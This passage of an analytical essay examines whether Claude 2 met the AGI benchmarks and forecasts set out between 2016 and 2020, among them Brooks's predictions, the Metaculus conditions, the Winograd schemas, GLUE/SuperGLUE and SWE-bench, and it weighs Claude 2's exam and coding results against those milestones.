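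Brooks thinks his predictions have held up pretty well, though he was a little too optimistic overall. A good score is easier to get than it looks, because he grades the predictions himself and many of them are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain date, which come true if nothing happens. In January 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for developments that look like something he had expected to take longer but are not, in his view, what people originally promised, such as driverless taxis that rely on remote human helpers. An unsympathetic reader could call this moving the goalposts.

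Brooks has also moved a standard in the other direction. In 2018 he predicted that 50 of the 100 biggest US cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a mid-2026 post, he decided to count taxis with remote helpers after all, which made his prediction easier to disprove. He still expects to be right, because he does not see how the leading company could expand fast enough. In the same post he declared seven predictions correct ahead of time. Two of these were that robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed, and robots that carry parcels through the front door, would not be in use before 2028. His predictions about the mouse, the dog and the six-year-old are still open.

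### Four conditions on Metaculus

On 18 January 2020 the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question about the date of the first AGI. Its author found AGI hard to define precisely and therefore tied it to established tests. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* lists four things that a single software system has to do, all of which a typical college-educated person could supposedly do with ease:

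- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the silver prize in the Loebner contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses sentences where a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
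- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms, after less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

To limit contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data), the system was allowed to have seen fewer than ten SAT exams during training. It also had to be "unified", so a developer could not combine a chess-style game player with a separate exam solver. For instance, it should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This requirement would have excluded the Perl program, which could only take IQ tests.

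None of the conditions involves a job or a task that lasts for weeks. The question's author acknowledged that it set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question, about whether machines could match people in an adversarial test. The four conditions have not changed, but the question now has a more modest title, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). A system that met the conditions would once have counted as AGI on the site but would now count as weakly general AI.

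### Exams and good writing as signs of human-level AI

None of these people wrote that passing exams or writing well would be enough to put a machine at human level. The Metaculus question on AGI came closest. A good mark in SAT mathematics was one of its four conditions, but the same system also had to hold a convincing conversation, resolve the pronouns and learn the video game.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected good school essays about 35 years before HLMI. Different subsets of them answered the two questions, so the gap does not show what any one person believed. Still, if many of them had considered essay-writing AI-complete, the two dates should have been much closer. Brooks also expected a good conversational agent some years before a machine at the level of a mouse.

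An older survey, from a conference on AGI, supports the same conclusion. In AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, participants estimated when AI would pass a third-grade school test, pass a Turing test, do Nobel-worthy science and become superhuman. They agreed on little about the order except that superhuman AI would not come before the rest, and they saw passing a school test as a separate and lesser achievement.

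Patel's remark has more support in mathematics. The 2016 respondents expected AI to produce publishable mathematical research less than two years before HLMI. They placed the bestseller and the Putnam competition about a decade earlier than that, still far later than the other tasks in the table. If they thought any of these tasks needed something close to a general mind, it was probably mathematical research. A listener in 2018 who took Patel's Shakespearean theorems to be new results of real interest would have had good reason, given the experts' dates, to think that HLMI was near. Amodei's description of the models' proofs in 2023 does not match results of that kind.

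Grace and colleagues dated the milestones one at a time, so their survey cannot show how respondents would have reacted to one system that did many of the language tasks. Someone who expected ten separate programs for ten tasks by 2026 could still have been astonished by a single program that did most of them, and might have called it AGI. The Metaculus question did require a single system, but it dates from 2020, after language models had begun to do several of these tasks without separate training for each.

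## How machines passed the language tests of 2018 before Claude 2

In 2018 language software was useful but narrow. Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (*New York Times*, November 2018; reprinted in a journal in 2019) that programs could transcribe speech, find web pages that answered ambiguous queries, and translate between many languages. But a program built for one of these jobs could not do another. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wrote in *GLUE* that most programs for understanding sentences served a single task and struggled with text unlike their training data. Researchers looked for a more general understanding of language with tests that seemed impossible to pass without it.

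### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one such test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as a replacement for the Turing test. Each sentence in it contains an ambiguous pronoun, and the standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to say what is too large. People choose the trophy, usually without noticing the ambiguity. If "small" replaces "large", the pronoun refers to the suitcase instead.

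Levesque and his collaborators thought simple statistics would not solve these problems. The two versions of a sentence differ by a word or two, and the test uses one at random. A rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one version and wrong for the other, so on average it does no better than guessing. The designers also tried to exclude pairs where the changed word gave the answer away. They rejected a sentence saying that a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. They believed the remaining problems required common sense. A reader has to know that a thing will not fit in a container if the thing is too large or the container too small.

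*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) is a history of the test by a group that includes two people who helped create it. The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six programs attempted a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems, and the best scored 58%. Most of the others had only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. People get about 92% of Winograd schemas right.

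Some researchers doubted the test long before any program came close to passing it, so they cannot have been raising the standard because a machine had met it. In an email of 5 February 2011, Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, that a prize would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and bring nobody closer to understanding. At a conference in 2012, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether success on this test alone would convince them that a system was intelligent. In 2013 several people suggested that programs should also have to explain their answers, but the designers saw no clear way to mark explanations.

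### Hofstadter and Mitchell in 2018

Hofstadter tested Google Translate, a system in everyday use, for his essay *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (*The Atlantic*, 30 January 2018). He asked it to translate into French a short remark about a couple who own two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the contrast. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that spelled out which car was the man's and which the woman's, and the program translated it into English as "his own car and his own car".

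Hofstadter concluded that the program processed strings of letters and had no notion of the situation they described. A friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger might fix such mistakes. Hofstadter doubted it, because more data would still relate words only to other words. He thought machines could in principle understand language, but that this was "extremely far away", an estimate he revised in 2023. He promised to tip his hat when a translation program wrote a witty and moving novel in rhymed English verse.

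That is a much higher standard than the milestone in the 2016 survey of researchers, which was only to translate about as well as an untrained fluent speaker. *Don't blame Google Translate*, a reply on the blog Language Log, complained that Hofstadter was criticizing the program for not being as good as he was. Hofstadter's essay is good evidence of how Google Translate failed in January 2018, but he would probably not have been much impressed by a program that met the survey's milestone.

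Mitchell took the title of her November article from a question the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota asked in 1986, whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020) explains that the phrase refers to the belief that people actually understand the situations they meet and machines do not. In one of her examples, Google Translate translated "I put the pig in the pen" into French using the word for a writing instrument. In another, her phone's speech recognition transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed". Programs that answered questions about a document also gave wrong answers when someone added a short, irrelevant passage to it.

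Like Hofstadter, Mitchell made predictions as well as describing the failures of 2018. She was "certain" that recent forecasts of human-level AI would prove wrong, including Shane Legg's for the mid-2020s, and she thought progress would probably require moving away from ever bigger networks and data collections. But bigger networks trained on more text produced most of the gains on language tests over the next few years.

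### GLUE and SuperGLUE

In April 2018 Wang, Singh and colleagues combined nine existing tasks into a benchmark called GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Programs had to judge, among other things, whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was favourable, and whether one sentence followed from another. Some of the tasks offered little training data, to favour programs that carried knowledge over between tasks. The best program the designers tried averaged 70.0 out of 100. On a version of the Winograd schemas, no program did better than always giving the more common answer, which scored 65.1%. The designers concluded that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods".

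Google's BERT came out six months later. Google first trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of text, then trained it further on examples from each task, a step known as fine-tuning. *BERT* (2018) reports a score of 80.5 on GLUE, against 72.8 for OpenAI's first GPT model.

Nobody had yet measured how well people did on the whole GLUE benchmark. For *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) hired crowd workers and estimated a human average of 87.1, when the best program scored 83.9. Programs overtook the workers a little over a year after GLUE's launch. But the workers had learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples, whereas programs had 393,000 examples for the largest task. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on small amounts of data, it struggled. Its high score was evidence of real skill after training on many examples, but gave little indication of how it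 would do on an unfamiliar task.

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues introduced a harder replacement, *SuperGLUE*, in May 2019. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human baseline of 89.8 less than two years later, with a score of 90.3. *DeBERTa* (2020) calls this an important milestone toward general AI but also says the model is "by no means" at human level in understanding language. DeBERTa's makers had good reason to promote their success, but they did not accept the test as proof of human-level understanding either.

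The half-point lead was also too small to mean much. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) points out that the human score on one SuperGLUE task came from 100 test items, with five workers voting on each answer. With so few items, luck can easily shift a score near 90% by three points. The word "general" was also a problem, because, as *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) notes, presenting a particular set of tasks as a measure of general language understanding suggested that success on them was at least progress towards a full solution.

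### Pronouns, GPT-2 and GPT-3

Programs took nine years to get within a few points of human accuracy on the Winograd schemas, much longer than on GLUE, and nearly all of the improvement came in the last two. Kocijan and colleagues say that the first program to beat chance on the whole standard set of 273 sentences scored 57.1%, in 2018. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, scored 70.7% with no special training for the task. In November 2019 Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% with an improved version of BERT, which they fine-tuned on thousands of new sentences modelled on the schemas. GPT-3 scored 88.3% the next year, again without special training.

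A language model can attempt a Winograd schema by replacing the pronoun with each noun in turn and checking which version of the sentence is more probable. This statistical method is far more powerful than the one the schema's designers had in mind, which used the number of Google results to measure how often words occur together. The designers now call that notion much too simple.

One flaw in the test explains some of the success, but not much. Trichelair and colleagues had found that word associations could solve 37 sentences in the set, or 13.6% of the total. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A program can pick the roof by association because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. Even if the program that scored 90.1% got all 37 right this way, it must have answered about 89% of the others correctly.

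Elazar and colleagues raised more serious doubts in 2021, arguing that lenient scoring, remaining clues in the sentences and knowledge picked up from huge training sets had all inflated the results. When they corrected for these, the scores of existing models dropped significantly. But they studied only models with special training, so their analysis does not cover GPT-3. Other researchers found that programs that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation for that choice.

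Programs had become much better at working out what a pronoun refers to, but this took less common sense than the designers had believed. Kocijan and colleagues admit that they were wrong to expect that a system able to solve the schemas would have a reasonable amount of common sense and could act intelligently. They think they had assumed that a machine must use common sense to understand these sentences because people do. People had made the same mistake about chess, but understanding these sentences is something nearly everyone can do.

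Sakaguchi and colleagues had already tried to repair the test. They paid crowd workers to write about 44,000 sentences for a new benchmark, WinoGrande, and used software to remove those that a simple program could solve from word patterns. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), when WinoGrande appeared, people scored 94% and the best program scored 79.1%. By 2021 another program had reached 91.3%, but Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in common sense over the same period. They also found that some sentences in the filtered set broke the original rules, including one about square tablecloths that contained its own answer.

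GPT-3 was less impressive on SuperGLUE. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) gives its average as 68.9 when it saw only one example of each task, more than 20 points below the fine-tuned DeBERTa. But without fine-tuning, and with the same single example of each task, DeBERTa scored 68.4, although this may be partly because it was not designed to work from examples in a prompt. Practice on the particular tasks therefore probably explains most of the gap between GPT-3 and the human baseline. The AI researcher François Chollet objected in 2019 to measuring intelligence by skill that a system can gain through training. GPT-3 fell well short of the human baseline, but its result was in one way more surprising than the fine-tuned DeBERTa's, because a single model attempted all the tasks without retraining for any of them.

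### High scores from shortcuts

On one test, a program scored nearly as well as people, but researchers later found that shortcuts explained almost all of its success. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) introduced the test, in which a program reads a claim and a reason for it, then chooses between two possible unstated assumptions. Suppose someone says to take an umbrella because the sky is dark. The argument needs the assumption that dark skies usually bring rain, not that they seldom do. The designers tried a simple language model, which did no better than guessing on the final test, and concluded that a program could not solve the task just by looking at which words occur.

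BERT got 77%, only three points below the average untrained person. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that this result came entirely from statistical cues in the wording that correlated with the right answers. When they built a version of the test in which the cues no longer helped, every model they tried fell to chance, which is 50% with two answers to choose from.

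The designers had inferred that the task required more than attention to words because their own programs had failed at it. Those programs had been too weak to find the cues. Niven and Kao's result shows that a near-human score can provide no evidence of reasoning. It does not show that the same was true of BERT's other scores, since each dataset has its own flaws.

Thomas McCoy and Tal Linzen reported a different shortcut in tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Programs tended to answer yes whenever the first sentence contained the second as a string of words. This often works, but it fails on a sentence such as "The man beside the dentist sneezed", which contains "the dentist sneezed" without meaning that the dentist did. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) covers such grammatical rules of thumb in more detail.

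GLUE's designers had already looked for problems of this kind in 2018. They wrote 1,100 extra examples to expose particular weaknesses, such as trouble with double negatives. A program had to recognise, for instance, that someone who has never seen a hummingbird not flying may still have seen a hummingbird. On a scale where guessing scores about 0 and perfection 100, a group of language researchers averaged 80 and the best program scored 28. The designers also checked that programs could not get these examples right by reading only one sentence of each pair, which earlier datasets had allowed. Distrust of high scores was therefore common among specialists before BERT existed, so later sceptics did not need to invent it to deny the machines credit.

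### Forecasts of two exam scores

None of this made people expect too much of the next models. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his group paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of hard secondary-school mathematics problems, and Steinhardt thought most people would get fewer than half of them right. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. *AI forecasting one year in*, his report of 2022, gives the results:

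| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |

The best MATH score at the time of the forecast was 6.9%. The forecasters had also given ranges, and both results fell in the far tails of their forecasts. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had surprised Steinhardt, who thought it too optimistic. When his group released the dataset, at least one person had told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for any machine.

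Some of the error was bad luck, because the record MATH score came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked considerably better. The website also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt separately hired Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Without that limit, Samotsvety still gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score would exceed 50% by 2026.

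Patel's remark lacked dated records like these, which support him on one point, that informed people were surprised by how fast exam scores rose. They do not show that anyone would have called the resulting systems AGI, because Steinhardt asked for predictions of the scores, not for what the scores would mean. The surprise also did not last long, since in *AI forecasting two years in* Steinhardt judged that AI experts had predicted the June 2023 scores pretty well.

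Progress was slower than forecast on one of the other benchmarks, which tests whether a program can still recognise pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Being fooled in this way was one of the weaknesses Mitchell had described in 2018.

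## Claude 2 measured against the earlier milestones

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, four weeks before Patel's interview with Amodei came out. According to TIME, it seemed comparable to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, so it is a fair example of what the best chatbots could do that summer.

### Scores at release

Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), gives results on two exams written for people. On the multiple-choice section of the bar exam, which most law graduates in the United States have to pass before they can practise, Claude 2 answered 76.5% of the questions correctly. Each question describes a legal situation and offers four answers. Claude 2 also took the GRE, which many American universities have used to select graduate students. The GRE tests reading and vocabulary, essay writing, and mathematics at about secondary-school level.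 Claude 2 scored above the 90th percentile of applicants in reading and writing, but about the same as the median applicant in mathematics.

Anthropic also reported Claude 2's results on two tests written for machines. In HumanEval, the model gets a description of what a short piece of Python code should do, and passes if the code it writes works on a set of test cases. GSM8k consists of school arithmetic word problems, most of which take several steps.

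| Test | Claude 1.3 | Claude 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, multiple choice | 73.0% | 76.5% | 45.1% | 75.7% |
| HumanEval | 56.0% | 71.2% | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8k | 85.2% | 88.0% | 57.1% | 92.0% |

The scores for OpenAI's models come from Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), which collects results published by others. The testers prompted the models in different ways, so a gap of a few points between Claude 2 and GPT-4 means little. Claude 2's lead over GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, is much larger.

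Claude 2 could also read up to 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) at once. That is roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel. Its answers could be a few thousand tokens long.

Patel's description of a system that aces standardised tests with open-ended questions only partly fits Claude 2. It did very well on the GRE essay, which is open-ended, but its bar exam result is for multiple-choice questions and its mathematics score was only at the median. It also got about one in eight of the school arithmetic problems wrong, which would be unusual for a person who writes better than nine in ten graduate applicants.

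### Real software problems

HumanEval problems are self-contained, and a few lines of code usually solve them. Three months after Claude 2's release, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2 on work closer to a programmer's job. Its 2,294 problems come from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a user's bug report or feature request that averages 195 words, and the model has to change the project's code to resolve it. The researchers then run the project's own tests. At least one of these tests failed before a human programmer's fix and passed after it, and others check that the model's change has not broken anything else.

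The average project had 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files, far more than any of the models could read at once. A search program therefore picked out files that shared words with the issue, and the model had to write its fix from those. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the problems, or about 45, the best result among the models first tested. A version of GPT-4 solved 1.31% and ChatGPT 0.17%.

Claude 2's score of 1.96% was partly due to the search program. Claude 2 did best with a short input of 13,000 tokens, but at that length the search found at least one of the files that needed changing for only about 35% of the problems. Claude 2 had to write a finished fix from the files it was given, whereas a human programmer could have looked for the right file, run the code, read the error message and tried again. Someone could therefore have built a system with Claude 2 that scored higher.

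Jimenez and colleagues also ran versions of the test in which Claude 2 didn't have to search for the right files. It solved 4.8% of the problems when given exactly the files that the human programmer had edited, and 5.9% when those files were also cut down to little more than the edited lines and the 15 lines on either side. The human fixes changed only 33 lines on average.

Many of Claude 2's failures were clerical. In the main test, only 43% of its edits matched the existing code well enough for the standard software to apply them. The rest failed before anyone could check whether the idea behind the fix was right.

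Although Claude 2 could accept a whole book as input, it solved fewer problems when given more code. When the search program supplied 50,000 tokens of code instead of 13,000, it found at least one of the right files for 58% of problems, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Jimenez and colleagues concluded that irrelevant code distracted the models, which struggled to find the part that needed changing.

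### Lost and invented information

Anthropic acknowledged a related weakness when it released an updated model, Claude 2.1, later in 2023. The *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* reports that models using Anthropic's first version of the long input sometimes missed information in the middle of a text. This is a serious fault in a tool for reading long documents, and it is easy to overlook because a summary that omits something from the middle can still read well.

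The appendix also distinguishes several kinds of error. A model may describe something that does not exist, as when a user asks for a summary of a document but forgets to attach it, and the model writes one anyway. It may also misremember a fact. Anthropic tested for this with 150 questions, many so obscure that it did not expect a model to know the answer, and rewarded the model for admitting when it didn't know. For example, a model unsure of the fifth most populous city in Bolivia should have said so instead of naming Montero. Claude 2.1 was significantly more likely than Claude 2 to decline to answer when it would otherwise have stated something false.

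A model may also misread a document it does have. In early tests of this, Claude 2.1 gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than Claude 2, and it wrongly concluded that a document supported a claim a third to a quarter as often. These relative figures don't show how often Claude 2 was wrong, but they do show that it had a lot of room to improve.

### Who ran the tests, and what Claude 2 had seen

Anthropic ran the exams and the coding and arithmetic tests on Claude 2 itself, and it had an obvious interest in good results. It described the model's faults with long documents in detail only when it had a better model to announce. This does not make the scores wrong, and they are in line with those of GPT-4, a rival's model from the same period.

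The SWE-bench researchers, from Princeton and the University of Chicago, had no stake in Claude 2. They had trained a competitor, SWE-Llama, which solved 0.70% of the benchmark's problems. People who introduce a benchmark have some interest in existing models failing it, because a benchmark that models can already pass is of little use. But the tests that decide whether a fix works came from the software projects, which leaves the researchers little room to grade the models harshly.

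Contamination is a bigger worry for the high scores than for the low ones. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Claude 2's training data ran into early 2023. HumanEval had been public since 2021, so its problems, or discussions of them, may have been in that data. So may any exam question that had circulated online with its answer. Anthropic's announcement mentions no check for contamination on any of the tests.

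The answers to the SWE-bench problems were public too, because the human fixes were on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Jimenez and colleagues compared problems from before and after the start of 2023. When given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.87% of the older problems and 4.23% of the newer ones. This small difference gives little sign that Claude 2 was reciting fixes it had seen, although the comparison is slightly inexact because the training data included some of early 2023. Contamination can only raise a score, so it might explain part of the 71.2% on HumanEval but not why Claude 2 scored only 1.96% on SWE-bench.

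### Two scorings of the 2016 milestones

In 2023, two people assessed all 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers. Levermore (2023), who worked at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, published his verdicts on 1 March, before GPT-4 or Claude 2 was released. He judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32, but said the true number might be anywhere from 7 to 15.

Levermore quotes the questionnaire's definition of a "feasible" task, which Grace and colleagues left out of their paper. A task is feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year, whether or not it chooses to. Nobody outside a laboratory can observe this directly, so he gave each forecast an extra year and checked whether anyone had publicly done the task by then. He acknowledges that this probably makes his count too low, since a laboratory may be able to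 do a task that it has not tried or has not made public.

Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, published the same year, gives dates for 11 milestones, Levermore's 10 plus the school history essay. The agreement is reassuring, although the two did not work entirely independently, because Alexander commented on a draft of Levermore's post. Alexander credits ChatGPT with five of the 11: answering simple factual questions, open-ended factual questions and questions with no definite answer, explaining a program's moves in a game, and sorting lists of numbers much longer than those it had trained on.

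Levermore and Alexander were both impressed by the forecasts. Levermore estimated that the experts had expected about nine successes by then, close to the ten he counted. Alexander found that they had been too early and too late six times each, and he was especially struck that they had expected good history essays in 2023, just when AI began to write them.

The essay forecast is less remarkable than that. Alexander and Levermore used the answers of respondents who were asked to name a year, half of whom gave seven years or less. Grace and colleagues' published estimate is higher, at 9.6 years, probably because it also includes respondents who were asked for the chance of success within a fixed number of years, a wording that tends to produce later dates. By that estimate, AI could write the essays more than two years early. Alexander also writes at the start of his article that AI began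 writing school essays "last year", which would be 2022.

Levermore measured the forecasts with a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the experts gave each milestone and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The experts scored 0.21. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Levermore also tried making every forecast later or earlier by half, and both changes made the score worse. He concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

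This may be too generous. Someone who had known only that about nine of the 32 milestones would be reached, and had given each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the experts. (Levermore's method rounds many of the experts' probabilities down, which may have reduced their measured accuracy.) The experts had a good idea of how many milestones machines would reach but apparently little idea of which. In Levermore's assessment, progress was faster than they expected in writing and programming, and slower in robotics and games. Machines had still not reached the Angry Birds milestone, which the experts had expected to come first.

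The dates may also have been partly lucky. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, respondents put the five milestones that Alexander credits to ChatGPT between four and ten years away. ChatGPT came out about three months later. Respondents also predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although a program had done so in 2019. Alexander suspects that many respondents give the same number of years for tasks that sound moderately hard, no matter when they are asked.

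### Marking Claude 2

The table below rates what Claude 2 itself could do, which is a stricter standard than what a laboratory could have built. It covers the survey's main milestones in language and reasoning, plus speech and poker, which other kinds of AI had mastered. Where no test of Claude 2 is relevant to a milestone, the rating is based on the two scorings and the assumption that Claude 2 could do what ChatGPT had done, since Claude 2 did much better than GPT-3.5 on the exams.

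| What someone had named in advance | Claude 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **2016 survey** | | |
| Write simple Python | Met | It scored 71.2% on HumanEval, according to Anthropic. |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | Met | Levermore and Alexander agree that machines could do this by early 2023. |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | Met | Both scorers again agree. |
| Explain a program's moves in a game | Met | Both scorers agree, and Alexander credits ChatGPT. |
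| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | Disputed | Both scorers count this as done, but Claude 2 invented facts, as Anthropic acknowledged. |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | Disputed | Alexander counts this as done in 2023 and Levermore does not. |
| Transcribe speech as well as a person | Met only by another kind of system | Both scorers count this as done, but Claude 2 worked with text. |
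| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Met only by another kind of system | Alexander credits Pluribus, a poker program of 2019. |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Not met | Both scorers found that no system had done this by early 2023. |
| Decipher an unknown language from a parallel text | Not met | Both scorers agree. |
| Serve telephone banking customers | Not met | Both scorers agree, and Claude 2 had no voice. |
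| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | Not met | Both scorers agree. |
| Write a bestseller | Not met | Both scorers agree. Claude 2 wrote a few thousand tokens at a time. |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | Not met | Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model of 2024, got 63 points out of 150 in a contest for secondary-school pupils, according to Anthropic. |
| Find and prove theorems fit for top journals | Not met | Both scorers agree. |
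| **Metaculus question, 2020** | | |
| Pass a Turing test | Not met | In August 2023 Amodei thought a model that merely seemed like an educated person for an hour was two or three years away. |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas | Met only by another kind of system | A program with special training had done it by 2021. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, according to Anthropic. |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages | Not met | Claude 2 could not take in images. |
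| Learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen | Not met | It could not see the screen either. |
| **OpenAI Charter, 2018** | | |
| Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy | Not met | Claude 2 answered requests, and it could fix only about 2% of real software problems unaided. |
| **Brooks's prediction, 2018** | | |
| Converse with long-term context and without repetitive patterns | Disputed | It could keep a long conversation in view but did not remember earlier ones. |

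Several of these marks are debatable. The one on simple factual questions differs from both scorings because Claude 2 is compared with an expert who can go online and look up, for example, the populations of Bolivian cities. Claude 2 had to rely on memory and was sometimes confidently wrong. It would have won on speed, and might have won on clarity if the expert wrote badly, but these are by definition questions whose correct answers are easy to find. Open-ended questions suited Claude 2 better, because a good explanation of why the lights dim when the microwave is on depends less on an exact fact than on putting familiar ideas in order.

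The disagreement about the essay is partly about timing. Levermore assessed progress up to February 2023, when ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 for most users. Claude 2's result on the GRE writing section came five months later and supports Alexander's view. But the survey's milestone also requires the essay to get past plagiarism detectors, and a GRE essay answers a set prompt that requires no knowledge of history. Inventing a historical fact may therefore lower a GRE score less than it would lower a grade in a history class.

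Claude 2's mark on Brooks's prediction depends on what counts as long-term context. Its 75,000-word context could hold many hours of conversation, and it could often correctly answer a question about a remark from the start. But it could not recall the conversation after it ended. Anthropic warned that even its 2024 models could not recall an earlier conversation unless the user pasted it in. Brooks had already marked ChatGPT down for the same reason, so he would presumably have given Claude 2 half a mark as well.

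The Winograd result is the most surprising. Claude 2 probably scored lower than the program that had passed 90%, even though that program was built for the task and could do little else. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both stronger than Claude 2, scored 87.5% and 88.5%. The cheapest Claude 3 model, which Anthropic considered at least as good as Claude 2 on most text tasks, scored 74.2%. Metaculus required a single system, so the specialised program's success does not count towards its milestone.

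It is harder to say how much the failures on the other Metaculus conditions matter. Claude 2 could not have read the SAT from images however good its mathematics was, and its GRE result, near the middle of graduate applicants, suggests that its mathematics was close to the required level. The question's author listed only things that a typical college-educated person could do with ease, and learning from what one sees is clearly one of them, even if someone could reasonably object that eyesight has little to do with intelligence.

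The rules also let a developer settle the question with a "confident credible statement" that its system met the conditions. If people disagreed, the question's author and two AI experts he chose would vote. More than two years after Claude 2's release, no system had settled the question, and the estimated date on Metaculus was October 2027.

The Charter is the clearest case, because Claude 2 fell well short of it on any reading of "most". Much valuable work is physical, and Claude 2 had no body. In software, where language models were unusually strong, it could help programmers with short pieces of code but could seldom complete a fix. Anthropic recommended it for everyday help such as summarising and organising information, and advised against using it where anyone's health was involved.

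### A description, a demonstration or a month of use

Claude 2 did not qualify as AGI by any of these standards from 2018 to 2020, and it was even further from the 2016 survey's HLMI. This counts against Patel's remark if he meant that people in 2018 had a standard that Claude 2 met. But someone in 2018 could still have heard his description and said "AGI".

Such a reaction would have been understandable. A listener would have had to fill the gaps in the description, and the 2016 forecasts suggest that an informed one would have guessed too high. The experts expected machines to master Angry Birds and laundry years before they could answer open-ended factual questions. A listener who shared those expectations and heard that a machine could answer such questions would have assumed that machines could already do the other two. They would have credited the machines of 2023, perhaps including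 Claude 2, with abilities that none of them had.

A demonstration would have corrected some of this, though how much would have depended on who ran it. Anthropic could have filled an hour with essays, sonnets and short programs without revealing a weakness, while a sceptic with a large software project could have produced repeated failures. Even an observer free to ask anything might have missed the facts that Claude 2 invented, since they look like real ones until someone checks them.

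The launch of ChatGPT gives some idea of how people react to a demonstration. Alexander recalls that journalists called it "shocking" and "mind-blowing". But the Metaculus forecast for the four-condition question hardly moved then or after the release of GPT-4. It had dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a language model called PaLM, which showed that making models larger still improved them. These forecasters followed AI closely and had already adjusted to GPT-3, so their reaction is a poor guide to how someone from 2018 would have reacted. They also had four written conditions to check, including one on playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a striking demonstration does not bring a system closer to meeting them.

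Within a month, a user would have noticed most of the faults described above. The user would have had to explain the same project again in each new conversation, found gaps in summaries of long reports, and caught Claude 2 making things up. Many people who had been ready to say "AGI" based on a description would probably have changed their minds, as Patel, who knew the models of 2023 well, had done.

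The software designer Andy Matuschak called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did as well as a typical well-educated teenager, or much better, on almost any intellectual task that was short enough. He was also fairly confident that a specially trained version could meet the first three Metaculus conditions, though he was unsure whether it could play the video game at full speed. Claude 2's exam results were similar to GPT-4's, so he might well have said the same of it, except that Claude 2 could not process images.

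Matuschak and Patel could have agreed on every fact about these models and still disagreed about whether to call them AGI. An observer from 2018 who used Claude 2 would have found that it forgot things, invented things and could rarely finish a programmer's job. Whether that ruled out AGI would have depended on whether the observer was comparing it with a teenager answering questions or with an employee. Patel's claim is plausible for a listener who had only his description and no settled standard, but it fails for anyone who held OpenAI's definition in 2018, because Claude 2 could do too little work on its own to meet that definition.

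## Nearer forecasts and claims that AGI has arrived, 2022 to 2026

Others besides Matuschak called the models of 2023 AGI. Over the next three years, more people announced that AGI had arrived, and AI researchers began to expect machines to outperform people sooner than they had previously forecast. But many people who used the new models every day still refused to call them AGI, often because the models could not do a whole job.

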